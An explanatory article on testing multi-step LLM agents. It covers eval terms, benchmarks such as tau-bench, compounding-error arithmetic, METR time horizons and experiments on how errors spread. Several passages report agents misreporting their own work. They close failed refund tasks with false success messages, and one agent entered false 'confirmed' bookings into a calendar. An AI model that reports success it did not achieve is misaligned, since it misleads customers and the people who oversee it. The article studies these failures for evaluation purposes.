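# Why evaluating multi-step LLM agents and their prompts is becoming an engineering job of its own

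## What an agent chain is and how one is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is software that runs such a model in a loop and connects it to tools, such as a database query or a payment function, so that it can do work that takes many steps. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, write code and research questions. They need to know whether an agent does its work correctly before they release it and each time they change it. This has proved difficult enough that a body of research has grown around it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents, and testing made up the largest share of the contributions. Some practitioners now treat testing agents as a separate engineering job, while others think it belongs to whoever builds the agent.

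### Prompts, chains and harnesses

On its own, a model answers once and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, as the AI company Hugging Face notes in a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Beyond its training, it has only the prompt, the text that a program sends with each call. A chatbot's prompt may hold the user's question and a few lines of instructions. An agent's prompt also holds descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: a model, tools and instructions. The instructions are ordinary prose, such as a sentence telling the agent to verify a customer's identity before it opens an order. No compiler checks that sentence, so a developer who changes it has to run the agent to find out how the product has changed.

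The model cannot execute anything either. To use a tool, it writes out a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The program around the model runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt. That program is the harness, and it also decides when the loop stops. The word is not settled. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after a staff member heard many explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at a 2026 conference and could not reconcile them. Some engineers keep "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop; in the broader usage, the harness is everything in the agent except the model. (An evaluation harness is a different program, one that runs tests on the agent.)

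A chain is any sequence of model calls and tool calls in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes between workflows, in which the developer's code determines the steps, and agents, in which the model decides what to do next, including which tools to call.

A shop could automate refunds with either a workflow or an agent. In a workflow, its code would always fetch the order, ask the model whether the order meets the refund policy, then pay or decline. As an agent, the model would get the customer's message and a list of tools, and might ask for an order number, open two orders and reread the policy before paying. The agent's loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are more predictable, and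 agents for tasks where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports fixed workflows in 16 of 20 case studies. Both designs pass each step's output forward, so testers face much the same problem with either, but they cannot list an agent's steps in advance.

### One refund, from request to confirmation

Suppose the shop builds the agent. A customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. A good run has five steps:

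1. The agent identifies the customer.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It reads the refund policy.
4. It issues the refund.
5. It sends a confirmation.

An evaluation, or eval, gives the agent a case like this and judges the result by a stated rule. The terms below follow Anthropic's engineering article *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, whose definitions also fit most of the research.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund case |
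|---|---|---|
| Task | One test case, with defined inputs and success criteria | The customer's complaint, an order delivered six days ago, a policy that allows refunds within 30 days; success is one $45 refund on that order |
| Trial | One attempt by the agent at one task | One conversation, from complaint to confirmation |
| Transcript | The full record of a trial (also "trace" or "trajectory") | Every message, every tool call and every tool result |
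| Outcome | The state of the world when the trial ends | Whether the shop's database holds the $45 refund |
| Grader | The code, model or person that scores the trial | A database query, or a support manager who reads the transcript |

One task can have several graders. Anthropic gives an example of a refund task with four kinds. One piece of code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another checks the transcript for three tool calls: an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. A third caps the conversation at ten turns. The last grader is an LLM judge, a language model that uses a written rubric to score whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had retrieved.

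### The message and the database

At the end of a trial, the agent may write "Your refund has been issued" after a successful refund call, after a call that returned an error, or without making any call. The customer gets the money only if the refund is recorded in the database.

Agents often report success when the final state is wrong. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded trials of customer-service agents from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The final state was wrong in 1,730 trials. Advani sorted these failures by their closing messages, using text patterns that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a 200-trial sample. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failed trials closed with a message that reported success, such as a $686 refund that the database had no record of. Across all domains, there were 616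 false reports, or about one in every sixteen trials. In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failed trials closed with a false report. Advani hypothesizes that this rate was lower because the simulated customer could check the state independently, but telecom was the only domain where that was possible.

So a tester who wants to know whether refunds happen has to query the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, worked out how to do this at scale. They built a mock shop with 500 users, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can alter the database. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. In one script a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and, if only one of these is possible, prefers whichever saves more money. The task's author writes down in advance the one change to the database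 that a correct run makes, here the return of the bottle. When the conversation ends, code compares the actual database with the expected one and looks for the required facts in the agent's messages, in this case two dollar amounts. The score is a product:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor in the score is 0 or 1, so an agent that issues the right refund but gives the wrong figures scores zero. The wording of the conversation can vary.

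This kind of test works only if the script allows exactly one correct end state, which takes work to ensure. If a script leaves out the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer may answer differently each time, and a sound agent will sometimes fail the test. Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times and checked every task with a low success rate for such ambiguities.

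Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can reach the correct end state through an incorrect run. For example, it might process a return without asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy forbids, and still score 1. Cao, Driouich and Thomas, whose 2026 study Advani cites, found procedural violations in 27–78% of the trials that τ-bench had counted as successes. Comparing end states also ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction, a limit that *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on agent benchmarks, accepts for simplicity.

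Tests can grade the agent's path as well as its result, but Anthropic found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order break too easily, because agents keep finding valid routes that the test's designer had not thought of. For the refund agent, it hardly matters whether it reads the policy before or after opening the order, but skipping the identity check is a security failure even if the right person gets the right amount. Someone who understands the business has to decide which parts of the path matter for each task.

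### What an ordinary software test takes for granted

In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on practice at Google, Bender gives a simple example of a software test. A calculator program subtracts 5 from 2, and the test checks that the answer is −3. The same input should give the same output on every run, so engineers can run thousands of such tests a day and investigate only when one fails. To keep results consistent, Google bars its "small" tests from using the network or the disk, since both introduce variation. Engineers treat a "flaky" test, one that fails at random, as a defect to track down.

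*AgentAssay* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind regression testing that agents violate, namely that equal inputs give equal outputs and that a test either passes or fails. Two good trials of the refund task will contain differently worded apologies and perhaps different tool calls. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", so the tester has to accept a range of behaviour and still catch what falls outside it. Large tests of conventional software, which span many machines, are flaky too, but an engineer can usually find the source of the variation and remove it. Much of an agent's variation comes from the model, which samples its output, and the engineer can't remove the model because it is the product.

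Four difficulties follow, and the evidence on agent testing is mostly evidence about one or another of them.

Errors carry over from step to step. If the refund agent matches the complaint to the wrong customer in step 1, it can then look up that customer's order correctly, apply the policy correctly and pay the wrong person. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) documents a real case in which an agent working on a reservation never took the page snapshot that would have shown whether the booking had gone through. It reported success anyway, then added two false events to somebody's calendar, with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed".

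The refund agent can also pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so a single trial is weak evidence of how reliable it is. To estimate how often it succeeds, a team has to repeat the test, and each run takes time and money.

Grading the refund agent is also more error-prone than grading the calculator, whose answer only has to be compared with the correct one. The agent's graders include a language model with a rubric, which can misread a conversation, and code, which can encode a wrong expectation. If the policy permits either a refund to the card or store credit, but the code accepts only the card, the agent will fail when it correctly gives store credit. A low score alone therefore does not show whether the fault is in the agent or in the test.

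The last difficulty is regression, the loss of something the system used to do well. If a developer adds a sentence to the prompt to make the agent stricter about late returns, the model reads it on every call, and the agent may start turning away customers whose goods arrived broken. Regressions can also happen when the prompt stays the same. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team that kept old models running beside new ones, because newer models can break a workflow built around an older model's behavior. Regression testing in ordinary software relies on stable results, but with an agent, a fall from nine successes in ten to eight could be real damage, ordinary variation or a grader's mistake.

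### What would make this a distinct job

A hard engineering problem doesn't necessarily create a new job. At one point in 2005, Google's web server team had to roll back more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead then required every engineer to submit tests with every change. Bender reports that emergency releases dropped by half within a year. The practice spread through the company, and writing tests became part of every engineer's work. Agent evaluation could also become part of every engineer's work rather than a separate job, and three criteria help to tell whether this is happening.

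The first question is whether the work takes skills that software engineers, test engineers, data scientists and the product managers who know what the agent is for don't already have. Data scientists know how to estimate a success rate from few trials, and support managers know when a refund is justified. The case for a new job is stronger if one person needs all these abilities, or needs a skill that people in these roles don't learn, such as checking an LLM judge against human graders. It is weaker if a short course could teach any competent engineer to do the work.

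A second test is whether the work produces things that need a permanent owner. A set of refund tasks becomes outdated when the shop changes its policy, and someone has to rerun the tasks and reread the results when a new model arrives. Anthropic holds that a collection of evals needs clear ownership. After trying several arrangements, it settled on dedicated teams for the core infrastructure, with product teams and subject experts writing most of the tasks. This is good evidence that the infrastructure needs a permanent owner, but weaker evidence for a specialist who writes the tests. The same article advises product teams to treat evals as routinely as unit tests, the small automated checks that programmers write for their own code.

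The third test is whether the work has separate titles and teams. These are the easiest to count but, taken alone, the least informative, since a company can create a title for work its engineers already do, or leave specialists under an old one. There is a precedent in conventional software testing, where Google long had separate job titles for testing products and for building test infrastructure. People often asked what the difference was, and the company ended up rebranding the infrastructure role (Google, 2016).

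## The arithmetic of errors over many steps

Suppose each of the refund agent's five steps goes right 95% of the time. If the steps don't influence one another, and any single mistake ruins the run, the whole run succeeds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, or 77%. In general, a chain of n steps with step accuracy p (the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly) succeeds with probability

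P(success) = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only about 36% of twenty-step tasks, so an error rate that seems tolerable for a single tool call makes the agent fail most of its tasks. Raising step accuracy to 99% brings the success rate to about 82%. To complete 99% of twenty-step tasks, the agent would need a step accuracy of 99.95%, or about one error in 2,000 steps.

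Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how long a chain can get before its success rate drops to a chosen level s. Taking logarithms of p^n = s gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Success over 5 steps | Over 20 steps | Over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 |
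| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% | about 138 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | about 693 |

Halving the error rate per step, from 1% to 0.5%, doubles the length of task a model can finish. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by only half a percentage point. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't, because ever smaller gains in step accuracy can still produce exponential growth in task length. They present the formula as an illustration and state that it assumes step accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the model never corrects itself. But in their own experiments, step accuracy fell as a run went on.

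### From steps to half-lives

Testers can't list a free-running agent's steps in advance, so it helps to measure a task's length by the time people need to do it. METR, a research organisation, gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each takes skilled people, mostly by timing people on the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

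Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. The agent has a constant hazard rate: for every minute that a person would need, it runs the same risk of failing, however far it has already got. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. Success decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon, T50, is the half-life:

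S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Under Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of T50, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 90% success it is a seventh of T50, and for 99% a seventieth. METR estimated these lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The ratio between them is 0.25, and the difference from the predicted 0.32 is within the noise.

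These task lengths go out of date quickly. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Separately, Ord changed his mind about the shape of the curve.

Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data in January 2026 with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

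S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1 the hazard is constant. When k is below 1 the hazard falls with time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction, citing values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the two models predict:

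| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 12-minute task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 2-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 104 seconds | 6 seconds |

The correction raises agents' estimated success rates on tasks longer than the 50% point and lowers them on shorter ones. The lower estimates matter to a shop that wants to get 99% of its refunds right, because it cares about the shorter tasks.

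I wouldn't be right to call six seconds a forecast, however, because the

 choice of curve matters enormously at that end. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% horizon is twenty times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not report one, since measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

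In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared about a dozen curves and found that the Weibull and most of the logistic versions predicted unseen tasks about equally well. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which distorts the fit. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply.

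### Easy tasks, hard tasks and an apparent decline

A curve like Hamilton's can arise even if the hazard never declines within any task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a step accuracy of 99%, and half are hard, with 90%. Over ten steps, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, an average of 63%. Over twenty steps, it succeeds on 82% and 12%, an average of 47%. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, doubling the length would square the 63%, giving only 39%. The hazard seems to decline because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones in the later steps.

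Ord raised this possibility in 2025 to explain the human results. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that it applies to the curves at issue: a Weibull fit with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. Such a mixture also occurs in practice. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

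Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because the task is equally difficult each time. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a declining hazard, and for several frontier models some evidence against one. That reading assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as the same work done on its own. Zhao tested the assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of sums. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The gap may be a different size in agent work, but the result shows that the assumption can fail.

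The risk of failure also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but climbs for longer tasks.

Within eighteen months, analysts read METR's data as showing a constant hazard, then a declining one, then neither. Any engineer can learn p^n in a few minutes, but knowing what conclusions a success curve supports takes statistical training. Many software engineers lack that training, though a data scientist may well have it.

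### When steps depend on one another

The mixed tasks also break the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. Their average step accuracy is 94.5%, so if steps were independent, 0.945^20, or 32%, of 20-step runs would succeed. The agent achieves 47% because correct steps cluster in the easy tasks.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a starker example with two steps and one coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each has an accuracy of one half and the chain succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still has an accuracy of one half, but the chain never succeeds. The product is a quarter in both cases. The exact rule multiplies conditional probabilities:

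P(success) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

For the refund agent, the accuracy that matters at step 4 is therefore the accuracy of that step in runs where steps 1 to 3 went right. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tried, multiplying the per-step accuracies together underestimated the success rate at every length beyond a few steps.

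### Mistakes that an agent can survive

Not every error makes a run fail. The refund agent may open the wrong order, notice that it contains no kettle and search again, and a clumsy sentence in the confirmation doesn't affect the payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls p^n "only a baseline" and sketches an alternative in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 60% survive. The paper's numbers are illustrative, but they show how much a forecast depends on the recovery rate, which p^n sets to zero.

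In practice, agents may rarely recover from errors. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But this sample can't be used to estimate how often agents recover, because it excludes runs that recovered and succeeded.

Trying to recover from an error can also do damage. If the payment system's reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the customer may receive $45 twice. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, naive retries after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the action's effect in 53% of trials.

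Adding a checker after each step carries a similar risk. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) replaces p with

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

where c is the share of errors that the checker catches, r the share of those that it repairs, f the share of correct steps that it wrongly flags, and b the share of those that its "correction" breaks. Take a twenty-step chain at 95% per step, with c and r both at 80% and b at 50%. If the checker flags 5% of correct steps, the chain's success rate rises from 36% to 43%. If it flags 10%, the rate falls to 26%. The paper predicts that checking matters most on long chains, but describes this as a hypothesis that its data do not yet test cleanly.

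### Why step tests do not add up to a chain test

Suppose a team measures each of an agent's twenty steps and finds that every step is 95% accurate. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, the agent succeeds 95% of the time. If each run contains exactly one error and no run recovers, the agent never succeeds. Any success rate in between is also consistent with the step scores. At 99% accuracy per step, the possible success rate ranges from 80% to 99%, which is still too wide to decide whether to release the agent.

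Separate tests also tend to give each step correct input. A test of the refund call supplies the right order, but in the chain the call receives whatever order the agent found earlier, which may be wrong.

Small regressions are hard to detect in a single step. If a step's success rate falls from 99% to 97%, it fails on average three times in 100 cases instead of once, a difference that chance could easily produce. Under p^n, if the fall affects one step out of twenty, the chain's success rate drops from 82% to 80%, which an end-to-end test will probably miss too. If it affects all twenty, as a change to a shared prompt might, the chain's rate drops to 54%. A team that tests only one affected step would see the same two-point drop in both cases.

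End-to-end scores have the opposite weakness: they don't show where the errors are. A success rate of 77% could come from five steps at 95%, from 26 steps at 99%, or from one unreliable step among flawless ones. Zhao recommends also recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. For the refund agent, the check could be whether it has the right order open before it issues the refund.

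The accuracy, dependence and recovery rate in these formulas have to be measured for each agent, in trials on tasks like the ones it will face. For systems in which several agents pass work to one another, even the general theory is missing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when such systems are more or less reliable than their components.

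## Controlled experiments on how errors spread through a chain

Records of ordinary runs are a poor guide to how errors spread, because the runs with early mistakes tend to be the ones with hard tasks. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the task fixed and changing one thing, such as the number of steps or a false figure planted in an earlier message. These experiments are less realistic, however, because most of the chains below do one narrow kind of work and most of the errors are artificial.

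### A running sum that goes wrong

The formula p^n assumes that step accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a running-sum task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds that number to the total so far and replies with the new total. The prompt supplies both the plan and all the knowledge the task needs, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

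Five of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake once the runs reached 15 turns. If a model were right 99% of the time on every turn, its chance of a run without mistakes, p^n, would not fall below half until about turn 69. For that to happen by turn 15, its accuracy on every turn would have to be only 95.5%.

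Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. A near-perfect first step is weak evidence of success over a long run even by the simple arithmetic, which overestimated accuracy here because the later steps were worse than the first. Testing the parts separately would also have been misleading, because the models were much more accurate at looking up numbers alone, or adding them alone, than at doing both.

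The drift depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had the same Qwen3 models keep a written counter that goes up by one at each step, and the counter stayed accurate where the running sum failed.

### Mistakes in the model's own history

Accuracy could be falling because models get worse as the prompt gets longer, or because their earlier mistakes, which stay in the prompt, make new ones more likely. In an ordinary run, the prompt and the number of mistakes grow together, so researchers can't separate the two effects.

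Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by writing the history themselves. They filled the earlier turns with answers in the model's own format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100, so the length was the same in every version. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suspect that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer the most likely continuation.

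The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained more planted errors.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected by earlier errors. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Other remedies worked less well. Telling the Gemma3 models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. Deleting all but the latest turns helped with a running sum, where only the last total matters, but a refund agent may still need an order number from twenty messages ago.

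Thinking also raised the number of additions a model could do in a single reply. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not do more than six. These scores come from models that are now several generations old.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks, at least in other kinds of work. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. For GPT-6 Astra, and for Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code harness, scores at 13 stages were about a fifth of those on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less in a different harness, Codex CLI, so a team can't predict how an agent will perform on long tasks from the model alone. The decline may not come from self-conditioning, though, since longer scenes may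 also contain harder steps.

### Damage outside the prompt

In the running-sum experiment, an error exists only as text. A refund agent's error may also have changed the shop's database, and correcting the text will not undo that change.

ChainSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, measures how an agent's earlier mistakes affect its later work by having it fix several bugs in the same program, one after another. When the experimenters reset the program to a correct state before each bug, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs. When agents had to continue from their own earlier changes, they fixed 36.5%. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) summarizes these results and reports that 48% of later failures were due to the inherited program. Because the experimenters didn't plant these errors, this is some of the best evidence that mistakes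 carry over in realistic work.

Removing an error from the prompt can hurt an agent's performance if the error's consequences remain. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested this by varying the record of an error separately from its consequences. Suppose the refund agent has paid a customer twice. If the harness deletes the messages about the first payment, it also deletes the agent's only clue that there is something to reverse.

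Models also seem to be poor at questioning their own statements. In a 2026 experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Chen and colleagues presented identical false claims either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate of explicit correction was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claim was presented as coming from another source. This is a reason to have something other than the agent check its work, which raises the question of where in the chain to put the check.

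### One false figure, four agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. They ran the chain on 140 questions and planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's output. They then tried to detect the errors at each stage, using a GPT-4o judge with no access to the correct figures and a program that compared numbers with reference answers.

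Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion:

| Stage | The false figure in the Boeing example | Errors the judge detected | Errors the program detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | States the cost as $71.2 billion | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | Calculates a rise of 8.3% from it | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | Explains the rise by supply chain disruptions | 53.2% | 65.0% |
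| Reviewer | Approves the analysis as sound | 50.9% | 67.1% |

At the first stage, anyone with the filing can correct the error by comparing two numbers. By the third, a percentage and an explanation depend on the false number, so they must be removed too. The reviewer doesn't have the filing and finds nothing wrong because the report is internally consistent. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 errors escaped both detectors. A stronger judge helps, and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0% of errors at the first stage. False percentages were easier for judges to catch than false dollar amounts, which often looked plausible for a large company.

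Singh and Pawar then compared three arrangements in a pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No check | One check at the end | A check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Their experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that the timing of checks matters more than whether a team checks at all. The checks at handoffs passed corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could only flag errors. The final check could not have lowered the number of errors in the report, so the small gap between the first two columns is probably chance. In the earlier experiment, a similar program detected 67.1% of the errors in the final text, and a team that sent flagged reports back for repair might have removed many of them.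 The result is good evidence that early checks with corrections work, but weak evidence that a late check would fail if it could also correct errors.

The fall in rated quality is also hard to interpret. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. But the rater scored only internal consistency, so reports got no credit for being accurate. Reports with the end check also scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, even though the end check changed nothing. Reports with checks at handoffs scored 0.23 points lower than reports with no check, which is a smaller difference.

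The experiment also tests whether multiplying the checks' miss rates predicts how many errors survive. Errors escaped the three handoff checks at rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and Singh and Pawar multiply these to predict that 10.6% will survive. But by their own count the three checks together caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped them all, more than twice the prediction. The second and third checks added only 1.5 percentage points to what the first had caught. The three checks mostly missed the same errors, so their failures were far from independent. Final survival was lower than 23.1%, presumably because agents also drop figures as they rewrite. With no checks, they dropped 39.3% of the errors.

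These percentages may not apply to a team's own chain. The planted dollar amounts were wrong by 15–40%, and Singh and Pawar did not test errors below 5%, which may be more common. The pipelines used two old models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the chain was a straight line. Singh and Pawar also did not try passing figures between agents as labelled fields with their sources, which might prevent much of the problem. Most importantly, the checking program had the reference answers, which a team that needs agents to find the answers would not have.

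Still, some steps have a reference to check against. The refund agent's shop can compare the order number with the customer's account before the agent pays. Singh and Pawar advise checking just before a step that makes an error harder to find, and it makes sense for a shop to also check before steps that are hard to undo.

### Do more steps make things worse?

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that answers improved along one kind of chain, whereas under p^n every added step lowers the chance of success. Their agents answered questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each later agent revised the answer. Over three agents, a score from 0 to 1 for how far an answer's claims lacked factual support fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

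In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, each agent received only its predecessor's text. In Jamshidi and colleagues' pipeline, agents also received the original question and all the earlier answers, so a later agent could reread the question and notice that a claim was wrong. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were corrected or weakened and 7.3% got worse. Some of the improvement came from removing content, as another 15.2% of claims were deleted or overcorrected, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

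However, the fall in the headline result could reflect a difference between the models, because GPT-5.3 evidently always came first in these chains and Llama 3 70B always came third. Llama's average score matches the third agent's average to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average is exactly the average of the first agents' scores. A smaller experiment changed the order. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with 0.418 when it came first. Errors probably did shrink along the chain, but by little more than half as much as the headline figures suggest, though even this smaller fall contradicts p^n.

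*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared an agent with designs that involve the model less. Each had to answer 20 questions about Java programs using Joern, a code analysis tool with its own query language. In the simplest design, the model filled in a short form with details such as the method to search, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. In another, the model wrote the query itself. The agent chose among five tools in a loop of up to ten steps. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the form produced the right result in 58.3% of trials, the direct query in 43.3% and the agent in 25.0%. The agent used about eight times as many tokens as the form and never solved a question that the form could not.

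Narasimhan suggests that errors compounded over the agent's steps, which averaged 4.8 per trial, but says the experiment did not isolate this cause. If each step succeeded independently 90% of the time, the agent would have succeeded in about 60% of trials, far above its actual 25%. A step accuracy of 75% would match the actual rate, but some step accuracy will always fit a single success rate, and Narasimhan did not measure step accuracy. The transcripts also point to other causes. In eight of the 60 trials the agent ran out of steps, and in some it found the right result but reported it wrongly.

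The grading also differed, because Narasimhan compared the agent's written answer with the expected output, whereas the other designs produced output in the same format as the reference. A more lenient grading rule raised the agent's score to 35.0%, still the lowest of the three. The comparison supports Anthropic's advice to use fixed workflows for well-defined tasks. It cannot show that agents do worse on open-ended tasks, because Narasimhan wrote the code behind the form to cover all 20 questions.

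### Predicting a system from its agents

If an error can grow in one chain and shrink in another, a team needs to measure its own agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such measurements can predict how an error will spread through a whole system. They ran each system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They measured four kinds of change, including factual errors and irrelevance to the task.

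From these pairs they fitted two matrices for each agent. A describes how changes upstream alter the agent's input, and M how a change in its input alters its output. For a straight chain of three agents, the predicted change in the final answer is

ŷ = M₃A₃ × M₂A₂ × M₁A₁ × z

where z is the inserted error. This resembles p^n in that it multiplies along the chain, but each agent has its own term, which can enlarge an error or reduce it. For systems with branches, the method adds up the contributions of all the paths.

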